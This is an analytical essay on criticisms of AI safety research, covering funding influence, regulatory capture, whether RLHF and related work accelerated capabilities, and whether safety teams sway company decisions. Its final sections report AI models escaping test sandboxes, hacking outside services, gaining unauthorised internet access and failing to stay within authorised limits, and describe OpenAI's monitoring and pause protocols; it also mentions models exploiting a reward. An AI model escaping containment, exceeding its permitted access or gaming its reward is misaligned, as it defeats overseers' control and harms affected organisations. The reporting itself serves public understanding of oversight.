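Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, treat the field as a community with its own values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They examine how it sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. They imagine a student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models to reduce the risk from AI, and spends her free time reading safety papers on the same forums. She could do all this without having to convince a sceptic. Ahmed and colleagues think outsiders need to understand this culture before they can evaluate the field's claims. That is a reason for care, but it doesn't show that the claims are wrong. A podcast episode, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, summarises Ahmed's blunter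 later position that the community keeps reproducing its own sense of urgency, much of it rooted in American fear of China.

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Gebru and Torres object to the goal of building artificial general intelligence. They trace the drive to build it back to ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, and argue that the people pursuing it use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. They prefer systems built for defined tasks, because engineers can write a safety procedure for a system whose uses they know. By this standard, a project to align a general-purpose system serves the wrong goal even if it succeeds. According to TIME, Timnit Gebru's institute, DAIR, also investigates the AI industry's dependence on poorly paid workers, a harm that safety surveys rarely mention.

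The AI Now Institute, an American research group, is mainly concerned with corporate power. Its *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) addresses people who oppose "corporate consolidation" and "tech oligarchy". Its *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) makes a more technical complaint about who decides how much risk is acceptable. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered risk analysis, proposed that nuclear power should never cause more than about 100 deaths a year per million people. But he thought technologists in a democracy should only measure the risk and let society decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies and safety groups of making that decision themselves. They say these organisations borrowed engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming", emptied them of meaning, and so made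 it easier for armed forces to adopt unreliable AI.

This "safety revisionism" is a fair description of a company that writes its own risk thresholds, but a poor one of groups such as PauseAI and MIRI, which don't want anyone to adopt advanced AI faster. Heidy Khlaaf doesn't dismiss safety. In November 2026, the AI Now Institute described her as separating real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims".

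### Activists who see research as cover

Some activists argue that technical safety research does net harm, and that even a sincere and excellent paper can add to the danger. In their view, a frontier company looks responsible when it hires well-meaning researchers and publishes their work. Politicians then see less need for strict rules, idealistic engineers feel better about joining, and the company builds stronger models faster than its safety staff can study them.

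One activist made this argument to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. Its job board listed openings at OpenAI and Anthropic, including posts in IT support and product management. The activist called the companies' use of safety work "align-washing". The charity removed one of the posts and changed little else. In the public discussion that followed, one person replied that safety staff can see what a company is doing, influence colleagues over lunch, and blow the whistle if it becomes reckless. The activist accepted that whistleblowing could make these jobs worthwhile, but asked when anyone would do it if not now.

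The activist's argument depends on safety research making politicians more lenient, but the activist did not show that it does. A company's warnings about its own models could just as well prompt new rules, which the next group of critics fears.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, said in May 2025 that Anthropic was hyping legitimate concerns beyond the evidence. By October he was accusing it of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", in remarks reprinted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry comes to control the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler thought this was the usual outcome of regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially vulnerable because the technology changes quickly,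 companies know far more about it than regulators, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

The charge grew louder after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down. In a second essay, on 30 November, he proposed principles for a law. According to the hostile summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the model, and the government could block it.

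Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) objects that audits are a fixed cost that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. A $20 million audit, for example, would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue, but 40% at a start-up with $50 million. Liability for damage, by contrast, would grow with the harm a product does, and Townhall points out that Amodei's September essay never mentions it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* adds that downloadable models may be the greatest long-term threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. Both articles question whether METR is independent of Anthropic.

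The fixed-cost argument depends on whom the law covers. A law about frontier models would exempt start-ups that train small ones, but it would burden rich rivals such as Meta and any newcomer trying to reach the frontier. Established companies also disagree about the rules they want. In July 2026, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft signed an open letter in favour of permissive rules for models with published weights, but Anthropic refused to sign. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry’s Black Sheep* treats the refusal as self-serving, but if restricting open models simply served established companies, OpenAI and Google had the same reason to refuse.

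*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which also opposes a central AI regulator, notes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules rather than seeking new ones. It adds that capture need not be corrupt.

### How co-option can happen without deceit

Research can also go wrong without corruption. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how an industry can shape science even when the scientists believe everything they publish.

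Funders' influence can start with the choice of questions. A company can fund scientists whose views suit it and then leave them alone, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial selection". Suppose 50 researchers study how to fix faults in chatbots, and another 50 study whether companies should release chatbots at all. A company funds half of the first group. Each funded researcher trains two students, and everyone else trains one. The next generation will have 75 people who fix faults and 50 who question releases, so the first group's share rises from 50% to 60% without anyone changing their mind. The advantage grows if funded work also attracts more attention, as *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) reports it does. *Brainrot* (2026) argues that current priorities overlook two risks, people losing their skills and becoming addicted to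 AI.

Researchers who need a company's models also have to stay on good terms with it. Social media companies gave academics extensive access to data until the mid-2010s but now restrict it. An AI company can withdraw access too. A researcher planning several experiments on an unreleased model therefore has a reason to delay the one most likely to embarrass its developer.

The company may then have to approve the paper. Suppose its staff try five safeguards, one works, and the company lets them publish only that result. Readers will think the problem is easier than it is, even if everything in the paper is true. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook research on failed measures against hate speech, though they assume the company has tried some.

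Standards of proof can also vary with the result. In a study of its platform's benefits for well-being, Meta counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 10% of the time (p < 0.1). Research with Meta on the 2020 US election found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The researchers corrected for having tested many effects, which raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, and reported no significant effect. The result would have been significant by the standard used for well-being. Correcting for many tests is good practice, so the problem is applying a stricter standard to possible harms than to benefits.

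Careers have a slower effect. A student who hopes to work at a frontier company next year has a reason to soften criticism of it. People who find the company's whole plan unacceptable mostly don't apply, so its safety staff tend to accept the plan. Some of them later become mentors and grantmakers, and choose the next group.

The people involved also tend to know each other, so a reviewer may be judging a friend's employer. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, has said that the communities around AI alignment played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how researchers worried about existential risk built an intellectual world outside the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths. Some experts interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) doubted the neutrality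 of industry research, and one suspected the safety community of prejudice against traditional academics.

None of this shows how large the effect is in AI safety. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) reports that in nutrition science, studies fully funded by industry were seven times more likely to reach favourable conclusions than studies with no industry money, but applying that figure to AI safety would be a guess.

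### The comparison with tobacco

In 1954, American tobacco companies placed an advertisement in over 400 newspapers, promising to help protect public health. They set up a council to fund independent scientists. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. Much of the research was good, but most of it had nothing to do with the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they rejected any that treated nicotine as addictive. At a trial in 1990, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools the council had supported.

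Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, find four aims behind technology companies' spending: to look responsible, to influence universities, to influence what individual scientists study, and to find sympathetic academics. They argue that the money can serve all four, whether or not the companies intend it. For example, Google told its scientists to "strike a positive tone", according to leaked documents.

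They also checked the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Among those who had published on AI ethics and whose funding was known, 19 of 33 (58%) had received grants or awards directly from large technology companies. All but one had some financial tie, which could be as slight as a past internship. But the paper's tables give the same 58% for AI professors in general (48 of 83), so the companies don't seem to have singled out ethics. The figures also cover ethics researchers, a group that includes many critics of AI safety. Safety charities, by contrast, get most of their money from wealthy donors.

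Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. Historians know what tobacco companies intended because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents, and nobody has comparable records from technology companies. Most people think technology has done more good than harm, and its harms are harder to trace than a death from lung cancer. Critics of AI also often can't do their research unless a company gives them access to its systems.

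A bigger difference is that tobacco companies denied their product was dangerous, whereas Sacks accuses Anthropic of exaggerating the danger. The comparison works better for companies that play risks down. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that industries can delay regulation by spreading doubt, and reports that five of one AI policy paper's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. AI companies' interests also overlap more with the public's than tobacco companies' did, because an AI company can fix many of a model's faults and still sell it, while the tobacco industry had no safe cigarette to sell.

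### How far apart safety and ethics researchers are

Safety researchers and their critics in AI ethics might notice each other's blind spots if they worked together more. Roytburg and Miller, who found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one group, also measured how closely coauthorship connects the two fields, using the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in their sample. The separation is real, but not enormous. Counting coauthors as one step apart, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the authors' safety and ethics labels.

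Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on very few people, since the best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the fields. But the figure was still 86.4% when the safety and ethics labels were shuffled, so most of the concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors, not from the divide between safety and ethics. They partly blame separate funding for keeping the fields apart, but they didn't collect data on funding, so they can't test this.

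### Replies to the critics

A claim isn't false because of who paid for it. Goble (2026) writes in *AI Guardrails Aren't Just About Safety. They're About Who Gets to Decide* that a "real danger and a commercial advantage can coexist." For example, a company that sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, but fire is still dangerous. Funding matters most when outsiders can't check the work. A company's motives matter a great deal if it asks readers to trust a report with the main evidence removed, but hardly matter if it publishes a test that anyone can repeat on a downloadable model.

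Many people also worried about AI before there was money in it, so companies didn't invent the fear. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that a catastrophic "dominance of the machine" was coming nearer. But this reply doesn't rebut the argument about industrial selection, which can happen even if every researcher is sincere, because funders choose which ones to support.

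The critics also contradict each other. Sacks thinks talk of catastrophe will bring too many rules, while the activists think safety research keeps rules away. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) cites Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge's paper *Anti-Regulatory AI: How "AI Safety" is Leveraged Against Regulatory Oversight*, whose title reflects the activists' view. The same project can hardly make a given law both more and less likely. But both groups could be right about different projects, or about a company that welcomes audits it can afford and never mentions liability. Someone who accuses a project of co-option should therefore be able to name the rule or decision it is influencing, and who gains from the change.

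## Does safety research speed up capabilities?

Whether a piece of safety research does more harm than good depends on how much sooner a capability arrives because of it, weighed against how much it improves safety. People who say safety research helps AI companies usually have in mind the method of training models on human preferences. Researchers who worried about dangerous AI worked it out, and a few years later OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT. That history is accurate, but it doesn't show that the research did harm. If somebody else would have found the method a month later, the researchers sped up AI by a month at most, and they may have learned something that makes later systems safer.

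### Human feedback, from Atari to ChatGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs by asking people which of two short clips of the systems' behaviour they preferred, without giving the systems a score to maximise. The method needed human feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of a person's time was enough to teach it a complex new behaviour.

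Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for a safety reason. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) recalls that most researchers at the time thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they weren't interested in what might eventually go wrong with the approach. He wanted a basic version working so that people would start on the harder problems. An attempt to use RLHF on language models in mid-2017 looked unpromising, and a larger team at OpenAI finished its first project applying it to them in 2019.

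OpenAI then applied the method to GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers for GPT-3 to imitate. They then ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Labellers preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original GPT-3 85% of the time (±3 points). They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original with 175 billion. Training the full-size InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days of compute, less than 2% of the 3,640 that GPT-3 had taken.

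InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some ways but not others. It gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often on one test, and on tasks where it was supposed to stick to a supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it was no less biased, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when asked to be toxic. Its scores on several standard language benchmarks also fell, though the team found a way to reverse most of the decline. The training therefore added little to what GPT-3 could do on those tests, but it made the model far more useful to customers, which could speed up AI by attracting money and rivals.

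ChatGPT followed in late 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. A commenter on Christiano's post argued that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had caused the equivalent of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved a lot since GPT-3, that ChatGPT was easy to use, and that the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had much the same effect.

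Two comparisons bear on this dispute, but neither isolates the effect of RLHF. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate its own highest-rated answers, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with a reward model. Christiano had seen only modest differences between them, although another commenter pointed out that the two might also have learned from different data. The critic preferred to cite Sydney, Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot, which one outsider guessed had no RLHF and the critic called "economically unviable". Others replied that Microsoft had probably just trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that older models without RLHF didn't.

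The two sides' estimates eventually moved closer together. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised AI investment by $10 billion if the total was $200–500 billion, an increase of 2–5%. He guessed that without the ChatGPT release, very advanced AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, partly because more of the new money would go directly towards general AI. Both estimates cover ChatGPT as a whole, and the critic attributed at least half of its impact to RLHF. Christiano estimated that his own work on RLHF and early language models made a difference of a few days.

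The causal link from the 2017 paper to InstructGPT is strong, since some of the same people worked on both, and the link from InstructGPT to ChatGPT is fairly strong. It is much less certain that this work makes dangerous AI arrive earlier, and guesses at how much earlier range from days to months.

Christiano's defence also depends on what the early start achieved. He argues that people can't productively study the failures of a method nobody has implemented, and that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then rush to catch up. A commenter objected that it would be better still if people then chose not to rush. Christiano conceded a more damaging point: he had expected methods such as debate to start working on fairly small models, and was wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers might have lost little by working on other things while someone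 else developed RLHF.

### Rewarding each step

A model rewarded only for right answers can learn sloppy reasoning, because two mistakes can cancel out and still produce the right answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared this kind of training, called outcome supervision, with process supervision, in which people mark each step of a solution. OpenAI collected about 800,000 such marks on 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems.

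A reward model was trained on the marks to estimate the chance that each step was correct. Multiplying the estimates gave a score for the whole solution, so three steps with chances of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.4 would score about 0.34. A separate model, based on GPT-4, produced many solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. This method solved 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a set of hard competition questions. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics and science, it picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

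Lightman and colleagues also thought the method was safer, because it rewards reasoning that people have approved. They called the result a "negative alignment tax", meaning that developers would gain performance by choosing the safer method. They hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it.

OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, on 12 September 2024, as Metz (2024) reported. Hunter Lightman is a clear link between o1 and the earlier work of his group, MathGen. He was on the o1 research team, according to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, and TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* describes MathGen as instrumental to OpenAI's reasoning models. But Lightman told TechCrunch that the group had been trying to make models better at mathematics, so it is doubtful whether this was safety research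 that advanced capabilities, and it may have been capabilities research with a safety benefit.

The link through the method itself is weaker. OpenAI has said that o1 learned to reason by reinforcement learning, but its public accounts don't show whether it rewarded individual steps. Digital Trends relayed a Reuters report that o1 resembled Stanford's 2022 Self-Taught Reasoner, a different method in which a model generates its own training data.

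The best evidence comes from DeepSeek, which published a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, about four months after o1's release. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the company tried rewarding steps early on but gave up because steps were hard to define and to check, and models learned to exploit the reward. DeepSeek instead used simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. A developer could evidently reach o1's level without process supervision, though DeepSeek had the advantage of knowing that o1 existed.

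Preference training has lasted better than step-by-step checking. R1's last round of training used a reward model based on human preferences, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Research on checking individual steps also continues, and *LeanPRM* (2026) uses formal mathematical proofs to produce the step labels that people once supplied. But much of the early progress in reasoning came from the outcome rewards that Lightman and colleagues had warned about. The step-by-step work probably sped up reasoning models less than its critics might suppose, and it also improved safety less than its inventors hoped.

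### Interpretability and the design of new architectures

Most language models are Transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to compare every word (strictly, every token) in a text with every earlier one. Doubling the length of the text roughly quadruples the computation required for this. State space models avoid this by keeping a running summary of the text so far, but for years they were worse at language.

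*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used interpretability research to find out why. Catherine Olsson and colleagues had studied "induction heads", parts of a Transformer that detect when an item is repeated and retrieve what followed it last time. They argued that this ability explains most of how Transformers learn from examples in a prompt. Fu and colleagues turned it into a small test, found that existing state space models failed it, and designed a new layer, H3, to pass. They also trained models with about 125 million parameters on ordinary text. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

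| Model | Induction-head test (%) | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100 | 20.6 |
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100 | 21.0 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | not reported | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | not reported | 19.6 |

This is the clearest case in which a finding about how models work helped someone design a new one. H3 nearly caught up with the Transformer, and Hyena, a successor from an overlapping group, drew on similar tests. But the effect on capabilities looks small. One of the older designs beat the Transformer with just two attention layers added, and H3 improved on that hybrid by only 0.2. A second test in the paper, which asks a model to recall several pairs of items, came from older work outside interpretability, so the designers might have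 found the weakness anyway. Frontier companies rarely publish their designs, so any later influence is hard to trace.

The safety gain is also hard to assess. Knowing about induction heads helps researchers explain a model's behaviour, but by itself it hasn't made a model safe. Larsen's wish that Anthropic's interpretability team would publish less makes more sense for findings that suggest better designs than for findings that only explain existing models.

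### When an evaluation becomes training material

MATH was meant to measure how well models solve maths problems. Its creators included Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt, who also work on AI safety. It had 7,500 problems for training and 5,000 for testing, but Lightman and colleagues moved 4,500 of the test problems into their training set and kept 500 to test on. They did this openly, and it was sensible because the reward model might have memorised a smaller set of training problems. The safety researchers' work on MATH therefore contributed directly to capabilities, but probably only a little, because a large company could have paid people to write more problems.

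An automatic evaluation consists of a task and a program that grades the result. Reinforcement learning needs the same two things. So if a safety group publishes a good test of whether AI agents can do a week's work unsupervised, developers can also train agents on it. Keeping the questions secret prevents direct copying, but a developer can still write similar ones. Training on a test also spoils it as a measurement, because a higher score may no longer mean that the model is better at anything else.

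Mechanize has built a business on this overlap. Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil founded it after leaving Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and made the FrontierMath benchmark with OpenAI's funding. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) said the company would produce the "data and evals" needed to automate all work, and valued the market at about $60 trillion a year, the total wages of everyone in the world. Mechanize now sells simulated workplaces to leading AI companies, whose models practise tasks such as debugging an application and learn from the grades they receive. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* reports that Mechanize raised $9.1 million in April 2026 at a valuation of $500 million.

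Mechanize's products could matter a good deal. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) attributes major recent capability gains to companies spending more computing power on reinforcement learning, which needs tasks like the ones Mechanize builds. But it is hard to say how much of Mechanize's effect to blame on its founders' earlier work at Epoch AI. That work gave them knowledge and probably contacts, but some of Epoch AI's work was also useful to people concerned about safety. Without Epoch AI, the founders might have started a similar company anyway, or AI companies might have bought simulated workplaces from somebody else.

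Christiano thinks people matter more than methods in the case of RLHF too. He thinks the strongest argument that safety researchers did harm is that they helped train language models at all. A funder who checks only a project's publications would miss this kind of spillover.

### How much sooner?

Whether publishing safety research reduces risk can depend on how long others would have taken to find the same result, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a safety team publishes a training method *D* months before others would have found it. Developers need many other things too, so each of those months brings dangerous AI forward by only a tenth of a month. If each month of lost preparation raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, publishing the method raises it by 0.1 × 0.2 × *D*, or 0.02*D* points. Suppose the team's follow-up safety research, which nobody else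 would have done, lowers the chance by 0.3 points. The work then reduces the risk overall only if *D* is less than 15 months.

| Delay before others find the method | Dangerous AI arrives sooner by | Added risk (points) | Net reduction in risk (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.3 months | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| 15 months | 1.5 months | 0.30 | 0 |
| 30 months | 3 months | 0.60 | −0.30 |

The project is worthwhile if others were less than 15 months behind and harmful if they were further behind. This makes it awkward for researchers to claim both that nobody else would have done their work and that its effect on capabilities was inevitable. The RLHF critic complained of hearing both claims.

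With the same invented figures for risk, a speedup of one to four weeks, as Christiano estimates, would add about 0.05 to 0.18 points of risk, so the project would still be worthwhile. Half of the critic's estimate, or 4 to 8 weeks, would add about 0.18 to 0.37 points, so the project might or might not be worthwhile. The disagreement about ChatGPT could therefore change the verdict on the project, even though both estimates are in weeks.

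The example assumes that the safety gain doesn't depend on the delay. If others would have produced the same gain along with the method, the team only made both arrive sooner. Suppose each month of earlier safety work lowers risk by 0.03 points. Whatever the length of the delay, that outweighs the 0.02 points of added risk, whereas a reduction of 0.01 points would make the project harmful. One commenter told Christiano that if RLHF was inevitable, his work must have made no difference. He answered, "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters." He is right, but starting early can do good or harm.

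### When AI systems do much of the research

Automated research affects both sides of this calculation, though direct evidence is still scarce. It may help other people find a method sooner. In the August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers, AI agents typically beat the best human ideas within hours. If rival developers can run similar agents, a safety team that publishes a training trick may be only weeks ahead of them, so publishing it would do little to speed up capabilities.

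On the other hand, METR's finding that the pace at Anthropic has doubled suggests that more progress now happens each month. If losing a month of preparation is therefore twice as harmful, the break-even delay in the example falls from 15 months to 7.5.

Tools built for safety research can also help capabilities research. Somebody could take the published code from the August study, replace the honesty tests with mathematics tests and leave much of the rest unchanged. Frontier companies probably have better tools already, so smaller developers would gain most. A safety team could estimate this effect with little extra work by having its agents try to raise a capability score before publishing.

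### What the cases mean for the four views

Someone who counts only work on the hardest part of the problem should judge RLHF harshly, because if preference training does nothing to make a superhuman system safe, almost any speed-up in capabilities is a net loss. But Soares also wants more interpretability research, and H3 shows that such research can help capabilities too. He would need to accept some capability gains or ask researchers to keep certain findings private.

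People who favour work at frontier companies can point to RLHF, which reached hundreds of millions of users, but they should also count faster AI development among its downsides. Process supervision is a weaker example for their argument. It seemed both safer and better, but DeepSeek dropped it when it proved impractical in large-scale training.

RLHF also shows a problem with requiring safety gains to outpace capability gains. InstructGPT became more truthful while its scores on several ordinary benchmarks fell, so it could fully count as differential progress. Yet it may have sped up AI more than any other case here, because it made the product easier to sell. Correlations between safety and capability benchmarks wouldn't show this, so anyone applying this requirement would also need to measure how much more people would use or pay for the model.

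Critics who focus on funding and power would ask whose preferences the models learned. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the preferences came from a small group of contractors, OpenAI's own researchers and, indirectly, its customers. The critics can reasonably say that a company will develop the kind of alignment its customers pay for. They still need to show that this displaced something better, since InstructGPT also made fewer things up.

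Better data could narrow these disagreements. OpenAI could train two copies of one model, one with RLHF and the other only by imitating good answers, and let users choose between them without knowing which was which. It could also say whether o1's training rewarded individual reasoning steps. Neither would show how long others would have taken to find the same methods, and the verdict often depends on that.

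Findings that a company has kept private are better evidence of that delay than forecasts recorded before publication, which nobody can check once everyone knows the method. If a safety team wrote down a method in March and an unconnected group published it in November, the delay was eight months. A few dozen dated cases would give a much better idea of the usual delay, and frontier companies probably have the records already.

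## Do safety teams change what their companies do?

A company's safety staff do research, test models, write rules and advise on releases. Much of the case for working inside frontier companies depends on that advice changing at least some of the companies' decisions.

Suppose a company plans to release a model in June. Its safety team finds that the model sometimes deletes users' files, and the company delays the release until August to fix the fault. The team may not have caused the delay. If the company's largest customer would also have found the fault and refused to take the model, the company would have delayed the release even without the team.

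Outsiders usually see only the decision and the company's stated reason for it, not the advice that managers rejected, which employees generally have to keep confidential. Influence may leave no trace even inside the company, since engineers who expect the safety team to object may never propose a risky feature. A safety team and an outside event can also both contribute to a change, as when a scandal prompts a company to adopt a remedy its safety team had recommended for years. Before crediting a safety team, it helps to check what other pressures the company faced at the time, such as a public incident, the threat of a lawsuit or competition.

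### Promises that didn't last

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems much cleverer than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. According to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*, OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024. By November 2024, OpenAI's alignment lead, John Schulman, and its safety lead, Lilian Weng, had left.

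The pledge was also less generous than it sounded, because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's total later grew fivefold, the pledged amount would be 4% of it. OpenAI hasn't published how much the team received. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he resigned that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Competition from OpenAI's other projects is probably the best explanation, and the episode is fairly strong evidence that the team had little influence over the company's budget.

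The end of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is much weaker evidence, despite the name. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that the company had moved the team's seven members to other teams. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the reassignments. OpenAI once described the team's purpose as making AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", but Platformer says the company created it to promote its mission of making advanced AI benefit everyone, so the team may never have had a say over any model.

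The disputed reorganisation of OpenAI's Preparedness team that summer is hard to interpret too. Specialists who sit with the people building a model may hear about problems sooner but may find it harder to object as a group.

Anthropic's policy change is more serious because it concerned a decision safety staff would most want to influence. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards weren't adequate. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

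Competition explains this change best, since the new condition refers to it directly. It is less clear that the safety staff lost an argument, because some of them may have agreed that stopping alone would only let a less careful company take the lead. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades AI companies, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped similar pledges, and that some companies cited what their competitors might do. Since four rivals all backed away from similar pledges, competition between them is a better explanation than internal politics at any one of them.

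### A few people in a hundred

Olson (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. The count she commissioned found that safety staff made up about 3.4% of employees or slightly less at four companies. Three of those companies said her numbers were too low.

Even an accurate percentage of staff working on safety would be a poor measure of their influence. Ten people who can block a model's release have more influence than a thousand who can only comment on it. But a small team can't test every model thoroughly or monitor every training run. Moving engineers from capabilities work to safety is better evidence of a company's priorities than the percentage is, because the company gives up some of the capabilities work they would have done.

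### OpenAI stops training, twice

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on jobs where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It says the company later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that run restarted on 28 August.

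OpenAI said it slowed down because of the breach and because of early evidence that Astra, a model it hadn't yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own safety framework. Safety staff typically gather such evidence, so they may well have contributed to the decision. But the breach best explains the timing, because the first restrictions came straight after it and OpenAI conceded that its monitoring hadn't covered every run in which models used tools.

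Safety staff probably had more influence over what OpenAI did with the time. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. On paper, this gives the teams real authority over expensive research.

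OpenAI estimates that the monitoring also adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the models it monitors. The company once promised the same percentage to its Superalignment team, but for research on future systems rather than for guarding current ones. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its main safety framework.

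In September, a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it set teams of AI agents to attack its defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments they ran in, and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October.

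The September pause is somewhat better evidence of safety staff's influence, because OpenAI said it had contained the incident and could have corrected the error and carried on. But another escape so soon after Hugging Face would have been embarrassing, and possibly expensive. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Any of them might have considered suing. Legal risk is therefore a plausible explanation for the pause, but there is little direct evidence for it, and no public document shows how much it worried OpenAI's lawyers.

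### The model that OpenAI held back

The best evidence that safety staff change decisions is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. In internal tests, the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says OpenAI halted the rollout because of concerns its researchers raised. Inc. Russia reported that on 18 November OpenAI described this as a delay and said it needed more time to bring the model up to its internal safety standards.

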